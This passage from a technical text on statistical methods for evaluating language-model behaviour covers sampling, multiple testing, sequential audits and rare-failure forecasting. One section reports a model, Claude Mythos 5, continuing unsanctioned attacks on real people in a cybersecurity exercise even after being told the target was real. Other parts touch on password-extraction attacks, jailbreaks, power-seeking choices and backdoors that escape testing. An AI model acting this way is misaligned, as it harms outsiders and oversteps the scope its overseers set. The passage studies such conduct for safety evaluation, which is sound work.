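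| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

The outputs must be independent, which in practice means 1,500 different prompts. Pairing can reduce this number to about 620 if the results overlap as much as in the example with 500 prompts.

With only 200 outputs per model, a test would detect the difference between true rates of 3% and 5% about 17% of the time. The observed difference has to reach about 3.8 points to be significant at that sample size, so an evaluator who got a significant result would report a change almost twice as large as the real one. A non-significant result would not rule out a large change. If both models showed the behaviour in 3% of 200 outputs, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 3.3 points either way, so one model's true rate could still be double the other's.

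### Testing many behaviours at once

Evaluators usually check more than one behaviour. If an update changes none of 20 behaviours and an evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Behaviours measured on the same outputs often vary together, which lowers that chance, but the expected number of false alarms is still one.

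The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 behaviours then needs a p-value below 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%, however the tests are related. The correction reduces power, so detecting a difference between 3% and 5% with 80% power takes about 2,900 outputs per model instead of 1,500. Treating the first round as a screen and retesting only the flagged behaviours on new prompts needs fewer outputs overall. If both rounds use the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms falls from 1 to 0.05.

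The correction for multiple testing has to count every test the evaluator ran. An evaluator who examines 20 behaviours and reports only the one with a p-value of 3% still has to correct for 20 tests.

### The AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (Wilson interval 11% to 35%). No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model described its target, a real person, as part of the exercise. This raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known that the person was real.

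To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run from a point just before a key step. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work from which the model continued. These indicated that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the live internet. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. The investigators ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, and a language model judged whether each replay continued the attack.

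The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued in 25 of 25 replays. An explicit instruction not to attack, added to the same 16 clarifications, had a large effect:

| Information given to the model | Replays | Continued the attack | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 25 | 25 | 87% to 100% |
| 16 clarifications and an explicit prohibition | 25 | 3 | 4% to 30% |

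The prohibition lowered the rate by 88 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 96 points, so 25 replays per condition were enough for this comparison. The evidence that the clarifications had no effect is weaker. Even if the model attacked in all 25 replays both with and without the clarifications, they could have lowered the true rate by up to about 13 points. That would still be a much smaller drop than one would hope for when a model is told that its target is a real person.

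The clarifications did change what Mythos 5 said when the investigators stopped the replay and asked it about the attack. It took about four clarifications, on average, before the model called the attack harmful and out of scope more than half the time. An evaluator who relied only on these answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's behaviour.

All these replays start from one transcript, so the intervals describe one situation, however many times the investigators repeat it. To cover more situations, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, two to five times each, and counted the runs in which a model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider. They do not give intervals for these rates. The table adds two Wilson intervals for each model, one treating all runs as independent and the other assuming that repeated runs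 of an exercise always end the same way, which leaves 100 independent observations:

| Model | Runs | Rate | Interval, independent runs | Interval, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% | 50% to 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 27% to 37% | 24% to 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% | 4% to 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 5% to 10% | 3% to 14% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
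| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0% to 4.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 3.7% |

Eight models make 28 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.18% for each. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra easily meets this threshold, whether the runs are treated as independent or as only 100 observations. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 meets it only if the runs are independent. Because every model faced the same exercises, a paired analysis of the results for each exercise could settle cases like this. The data show no significant difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is also not quite fair, because Opus 4.8 ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process, in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

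The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is much too large to be noise. Its cause is less clear, because the newer Claude models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested.

### Testing whether a change to the input has any effect

The replays measured one behaviour chosen in advance. An evaluator may instead want to know whether a change affects a model's answers at all, without specifying the kind of effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for this. Comparing one answer from before the change with one from after would not show whether the change had an effect, because two answers to an identical prompt usually differ too.

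The evaluator draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the answers are. The similarities among answers to the original prompt reflect ordinary sampling variation. If the change had no effect, the similarities between those answers and the answers to the altered prompt should have a similar distribution. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

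A permutation test can show whether the observed distance is unusually large. The evaluator pools all 2k answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of k, and recomputes the distance each time. If the change had no effect, the real split is one of many equally likely ones. If c of B random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), which is 0.5% for c = 4 and B = 999. The evaluator must shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent. The test needs no new calls to the model, which are usually the main cost.

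The same procedure works if the evaluator keeps the prompt and swaps the model. Rauba and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4 and found that only two gave significantly different answers from it. They probably found so few differences more because the samples were small and the similarity measure was coarse than because the models were alike. There are more powerful tests for telling endpoints apart, which compare the whole output distribution.

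In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four non-medical roles, including a comedian and a child, to alter them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, while five of the eight with non-medical roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests with medical roles and 6 of 28 with non-medical roles were significant. They conclude that smaller models are less robust. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its results were significant for three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones, which is closer to the expected pattern than GPT-4's results.

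These results are fragile. Of the 72 tests in the experiment, 18 were significant, when about 3.6 should be by chance. Only two had p-values below 0.1%, so at most two would survive the Bonferroni correction that Rauba and colleagues suggest for testing many changes. The choice of embedding model matters even more. None of the eight medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all eight did with each of three other embedding models. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance also made all eight significant. Rauba and colleagues point out that the child and comedian roles usually still had the largest effects. That supports using the test to rank changes, but the claim that a medical role leaves the answers unchanged depends on the embedding model and the distance measure.

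A better use of the test may be to check whether a model responds to the right details. Rauba and colleagues altered descriptions of patients in requests for advice about heart disease. Some changes, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant changes that produced a significant result, and the true positive rate is the share of relevant changes that did. Phi-3 performed best when the allowed false positive rate was 1%, and Mistral 7B performed best when it was 5%.

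Almost any edit to a prompt slightly alters some token probabilities, so a sensitive test with enough samples will nearly always find a difference. An evaluator who monitors a model for months therefore needs to say how much change is acceptable.

### Testing as the data arrive

Monitoring also makes it tempting to check results as they come in and stop once they are significant, which raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test. For a test at the 5% level, checking after each of ten equal batches raises the rate to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false positive is practically certain.

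Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted a sequential test that avoids this problem and lets the evaluator set a tolerance. It treats evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the two models differ. For each new prompt, the evaluator does the following:

1. Send the prompt to the original model and to the current one, and score both answers for the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores b and b′.
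2. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier prompts to tell the models apart. Its output always lies between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the gambler's wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. If the wealth has reached 20, stop and report a change. If not, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt.

If the tolerance is zero and the behaviour is either present or absent, a bet might multiply the wealth by 1.26 when only the current model shows the behaviour, by 0.74 when only the original does, and by 1 otherwise. If the models behave alike, gains and losses are equally likely and the wealth stays at 1 on average. If the current model shows the behaviour more often, gains are more likely and the wealth tends to grow.

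The test limits false alarms because the network fixes its bet before it receives the new scores. When nothing has changed, no betting strategy can raise the expected wealth above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however long the test runs, so the evaluator can check after every prompt and stop at any time. A false positive rate of 1% would need a threshold of 100.

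The betting test does not need many more samples than the fixed-size test. For independent outputs with rates of 3% and 5%, a test that used the best bet from the start would reach the threshold of 20 after about 1,100 prompts on average, while the fixed-size test needs 1,500 for 80% power. In practice the network has to learn how to bet, which takes more prompts, but a large change ends the test early.

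Richter and colleagues compared the sequential test with a standard two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on pairs of outputs from identical models, checking after every 25 samples up to 4,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised false alarms in 4 of 72 runs, and the sequential test in 1. These numbers are too small to demonstrate much, and the case for the sequential test rests on the mathematics.

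#### Toxicity

In their first case study, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, saving ten checkpoints of each during the process. They gave the models prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer samples for checkpoints that had changed more. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

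They then made five versions of Llama 3 by training it further on different groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing code. All five were more toxic than the original. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. With up to 4,000 samples, the test detected all five versions in each of 24 runs. At much higher tolerances it detected none. The most toxic version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained to refuse less.

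#### Translation

In the second study, a hypothetical developer wants an alarm only if translation quality changes by more than it would after a change of prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. The tolerance corresponding to this change of prompt was 0.0072. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and the test detected a difference between it and Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

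The result was different for larger models. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, so the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604, about eight times the earlier one. Aya 23 35B scored 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama 3 70B without examples, yet the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 samples. The test did what the developer specified, but its result depends heavily on the tolerance.

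#### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance is hard to interpret. It limits the largest average difference that the network could find between the two models' scores, and Richter and colleagues' estimate of this difference kept growing as they gave the network more data. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore does not correspond to a fixed difference in toxicity.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the test would usually miss a rise from 3% to 5% in the rate of a yes-or-no behaviour. For such a behaviour, the distance is nearly the same as the difference in rates, so this rise is about twice the tolerance. However, dividing by e^0.01 reduces the gambler's wealth by about 1% on every prompt, while the best bet on the rise increases it by only about 0.26% per prompt if the outputs are independent, so the wealth would shrink. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change beyond the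 tolerance, but only if the bets still gain enough after this deduction. For a single rate, it is probably simpler to compute a confidence interval for the difference and report a change when the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, provided the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance.

The test also needs a usable score for the behaviour. It can tolerate random errors in that score, since adding noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but didn't change the eventual detection rate. There may be no reliable score for deception or deliberate underperformance. The test can also only detect a change that its prompts bring out. Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, the two models' scores will look alike however long the test runs.

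## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in a test

An evaluator who samples a model 1,000 times and sees no failures may be tempted to conclude that the model is safe. A count of zero does limit how common failures can be, but the limit is often too weak for a model with millions of users. If the true rate is θ and the outputs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

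$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 outputs the bound is 0.3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. The interval's upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

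A model that fails 0.3% of the time would fail about 3,000 times in a million requests. If it failed once in a million requests on average, the chance of at least one failure in a million requests would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%. A test of 1,000 outputs would have a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure this rare. To lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million independent outputs with no failures.

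Some behaviours that developers track are nearly this rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic graders flagged disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers GPT-5.4 gave to ChatGPT users. A random sample of 1,000 answers would have a 96% chance of containing no flagged answers.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only one in five, the bound for 1,000 outputs rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The bound is also weaker when the outputs are clustered by prompt. With 50 answers to each of 20 prompts, it is about 14%, because one prompt in seven could be susceptible without any of them being among the 20.

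When OpenAI looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times, because an auditor could easily overlook one strange conversation among 700,000. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any one of them had to be at most 0.5%. These requirements give an upper bound of 0.00286%, a rate at which 20 cases would be expected in the sample. The 3/n rule would have given 0.0004%. The audit found nothing new, but there is little evidence that it would reliably find a behaviour that occurred ten times. The main support is a retrospective check in which a similar audit found one fairly common behaviour of an earlier model.

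Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily from inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correcting for the oversampling. This works well when the evaluator already knows where the failures are. Suppose questions about drug doses make up 1 in 1,000 requests, and an evaluator takes half of a 1,000-prompt test from them. If the model fails on 25 of these 500 prompts, dose questions contribute 0.001 × 5%, or 5 failures per 100,000 requests. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would contain about one dose question, too few to measure this. But if the model never fails on the other 500 prompts, the evaluator can conclude only that it fails on less than about 0.6% of other requests, and that limit is over 100 times the contribution from dose questions.

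### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if the evaluator keeps asking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They took one answer to each request with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. A language model trained for the purpose judged which answers were harmful.

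| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 230. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

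The figures in the last column are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag. The judge cannot have made mistakes this often on every model, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. It could still make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's, so the reversal between Llama and Qwen is less certain than the general pattern. A person would need to read the flagged answers to settle this.

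In the last column, a request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 also counts the same as one that produces 5,000. An evaluator usually needs the per-prompt probability itself. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, plain sampling takes about a million answers to get a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing answers from a variant of the model that is more prone to the behaviour, then correcting for the difference between the two models. If P(y) is the probability that the tested model gives answer y, and V(y) is the probability that the variant gives it, the estimate from k answers is

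$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{V(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where h(y) is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the answer and 0 if not. The ratio P(y)/V(y) is the answer's weight. An answer that the variant gives 1,000 times as often as the tested model counts as a thousandth of a case.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average over many repetitions. The variant gives each answer y with probability V(y), so the expected value of one term is

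$$\sum_y V(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{V(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = p$$

Suppose only two possible answers, A and B, show the behaviour:

| Answer | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

The true probability of the behaviour is 0.01%. A sample of 500 answers from the variant would contain about 50 instances each of A and B, giving an estimate of (50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002)/500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate. A sample of 500 answers from the tested model would have a 95% chance of containing neither A nor B.

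Plain sampling would need over 1,000 times as many answers to match this precision, but the reduction is much smaller in practice. The weight of a real answer is a product of ratios for hundreds of tokens, so weights vary enormously and a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also measured how often two models invented facts or flattered the user in reply to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

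The evidence is weakest for the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for one case runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, which is far too small to check with 10,000 samples.

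#### What the variant has to cover

For the estimate to be unbiased, the variant must be able to give every harmful answer that the tested model can give, and in practice it must give them reasonably often. Suppose a third harmful answer, C, has a probability of 0.01% under the tested model but 0.0001% under the variant. The true probability of the behaviour is now 0.02%. A sample of 500 answers from the variant will almost certainly miss C and give an estimate of about 0.01%, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable. About one sample in 2,000 will include C, whose weight is 100, and give an estimate of about 20%. The estimate is still unbiased, but nearly every sample gives about half the true value.

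Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that building a variant that covers every kind of failure generally requires the knowledge the evaluator is trying to gain. They add that the method deliberately produces many failures, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage. This is a smaller problem for text that only a judge will read than for an agent with access to real systems.

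The method also needs the probability of each answer under both models. Angell and colleagues' variant requires access to the weights, so an outside evaluator could not use it on a closed model. Their experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before answering. The later paper *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses the same problem for agents.

### Lower bounds and very small probabilities

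When a sample contains no failures, the lower end of a confidence interval is zero, so sampling alone cannot show that a failure is possible. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower bound by searching through possible continuations of a prompt and adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The true probability is at least this total, because the search may miss other harmful answers. If the search finds one harmful answer with a probability of one in a billion, the per-prompt probability of a harmful answer is at least one in a billion. This bound has no sampling error, but it still depends on the judge and cannot show that a model is safe. Together with 1,000 sampled answers that contain no failures, it would only place the probability between one in a billion and 0.3%.

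Other methods try to estimate the probability without a separate model that is more prone to failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete answer and repeatedly cuts it off at some point and regenerates the rest. It accepts or rejects each new version by a rule that favours unusual answers, then corrects for this bias afterwards.

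Dorman and colleagues tested their method by estimating how often a model with about 8 million parameters, which writes children's stories, would produce something very hard to read. According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study outputs that the method estimates would occur once in a hundred trillion samples. This setting is very different from measuring refusals or deception in a large model, where the behaviour is harder to score.

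Nobody can check an estimate of one in a hundred trillion by plain sampling. Ordinary measures of error don't help much either, since estimates of one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand are both within 0.001 percentage points of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for such small probabilities. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

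### Forecasting the worst prompt

An accurate probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without changing their meaning or trying to defeat the safety training. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. Users will phrase requests in far more ways than any test includes, so the worst prompt they use will probably be worse than any in the test.

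Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse the results would be with more prompts than a test contains. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour, look at how the highest values are spread, and extend the pattern to a larger number of prompts. A pass-or-fail test discards this information. A prompt with a 0.1% probability and one with a one-in-a-billion probability will both usually pass, but the first is a much stronger warning.

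The method works on a transformed probability, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The logarithms are natural. A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 2% has −1.36 and 50% has 0.37. The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit, so a forecast on this scale cannot convert to a probability above 1.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m prompts in the test and convert it to a score.
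2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all prompts that score at least as high as i/m.
3. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment with n prompts, extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n, and read off the score.
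5. Convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches, setting S to 1/n in the equation of the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues mistakenly put a minus sign before b in this formula. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form.

Suppose a test with 1,000 prompts gives a slope of −8 and an intercept of −22.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the score by log(10)/8, or 0.29, which multiplies −log p by 0.75:

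| Prompts | −log p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

With 100 times as many prompts, the worst prompt is about 20 times as likely to produce the behaviour. The misprinted formula would have given 99% at 100,000 prompts.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, which in the example is one in 100,000 for a threshold of 2%. The other is the probability of at least one failure when users send n prompts and receive one answer to each:

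$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A model can be likely to fail at least once across many prompts even if it is unlikely to fail on any one of them. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each of 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

#### Why a straight line

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches one of three standard forms. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given value falls in a nearly straight line once that value is high enough. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the amount of training rises. They treat searching through more prompts as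 a similar optimisation. The analogy makes the form plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it predicts.

Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the Gumbel form alone does not justify fitting a line to the logarithm of the tail. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal distribution's tail is curved, so a line fitted to part of it would overestimate how far the tail extends.

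### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

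Some errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 3,000. Many of these misses were probably harmless, because some of the true probabilities were tiny. The average error in the probability itself was below 2 percentage points.

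Forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold were typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this figure underestimates the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword. The forecasts were useful but rough. They missed the worst prompt's probability by 17 percentage points on average, and three quarters of the time they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

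Another experiment examined whether any of a large number of system prompts would lead a model to choose a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power, in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. That average includes questions for which the test had already produced the misaligned choice. Only the other questions need a forecast, and for those the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

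The forecasts in these experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test prompts always came from the same distribution as those in the simulated deployment. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the largest range they tested.

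### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches. The worst of n prompts exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. A method that predicted Q(n) perfectly would therefore underestimate the worst score about 63% of the time. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time, so they must usually have been above Q(n).

Schwarzer and Niekum show that much of this comes from fitting a line to only ten points. The ten highest scores in a test depend partly on chance, which makes the fitted line too flat on average. A flatter line has to extend further before it reaches a share of 1/n, so the forecast score is too high. The error grows with the ratio of deployment size to test size. In a million simulated trials at each of five ratios, the average error matched their formula almost exactly.

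Applying their results to the example with 1,000 test prompts, and averaging on the score scale, gives the following:

| Prompts in use | Typical worst prompt | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6% | 13% |

The forecasts are too high by a factor of up to about two, even though the tail in the example is perfectly straight. For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating, and this error is small compared with the others that Jones and colleagues observed.

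If the tail is curved, the forecast is too high when high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low when they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such curves in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, scoring the conversations by measures such as answer length and toxicity. Forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 ranged from somewhat too low on one measure to much too high on toxicity. A fixed correction would therefore not work for every behaviour, and an evaluator would have to check the shape of the tail for each one.

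### When the test misses a kind of input

A forecast is dangerous when it is much too low, which can happen if the test contained no example of a rare kind of input on which the model often fails. Anthropic compares its method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at shallow depths. Many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken only above that layer would not reveal the drop.

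If this kind of input makes up a share ε of all prompts, the probability that it is missing from a test of m prompts but present among N prompts in use is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a kind, and the model fails on these prompts half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 prompts in use would almost certainly include some, about ten on average. In the running example, the forecast failure rate for the worst prompt would be a few per cent when the true rate is 50%, and users would see about five failures from these prompts alone.

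Schwarzer and Niekum built a case like this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They gave it a one-word password with an instruction never to reveal it, then sent it prompts meant to extract the password. Most prompts were moderately difficult, and a small fraction were optimised attacks that a small test would usually miss. In one illustration, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponds to a 35% chance of revealing the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

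The proposed remedy is to train the model further until its failures are easier to forecast. An early version of this training often made the model more predictable by making it fail more, so any change that would raise the risk on a prompt was then blocked. The final version reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on the small model, but only about 1.4-fold in three runs on an 8-billion-parameter model. The training prompts included optimised attacks on other passwords, so the experiment shows that training can help with a kind of attack the developer already knows about, but does not test an unknown kind.

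An evaluator can also search directly for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching among the wrong inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the first problem by estimating how probable severe cases are under a reference distribution of prompts. The method needs only the model's outputs and found severe cases of excessive resource use in tests on ten open-weight and two frontier models.

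The 3/n bound applies to kinds of input as well as to failures. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind that makes up more than 0.3% of use, but it may easily miss a rarer one. The evaluator can't tell from the test results which kinds are missing, and so has to compare the inputs in use with those in the test, which is the purpose of out-of-distribution detection.

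## Testing whether two endpoints answer from the same distribution

A measured behaviour rate applies to the checkpoint and settings that produced it. An endpoint may later serve a different checkpoint or use different settings under the same name. Users cannot see such a change directly, but they can compare the endpoint's answers with answers from a trusted source, which may be published weights run locally or the same endpoint on the day the rate was measured.

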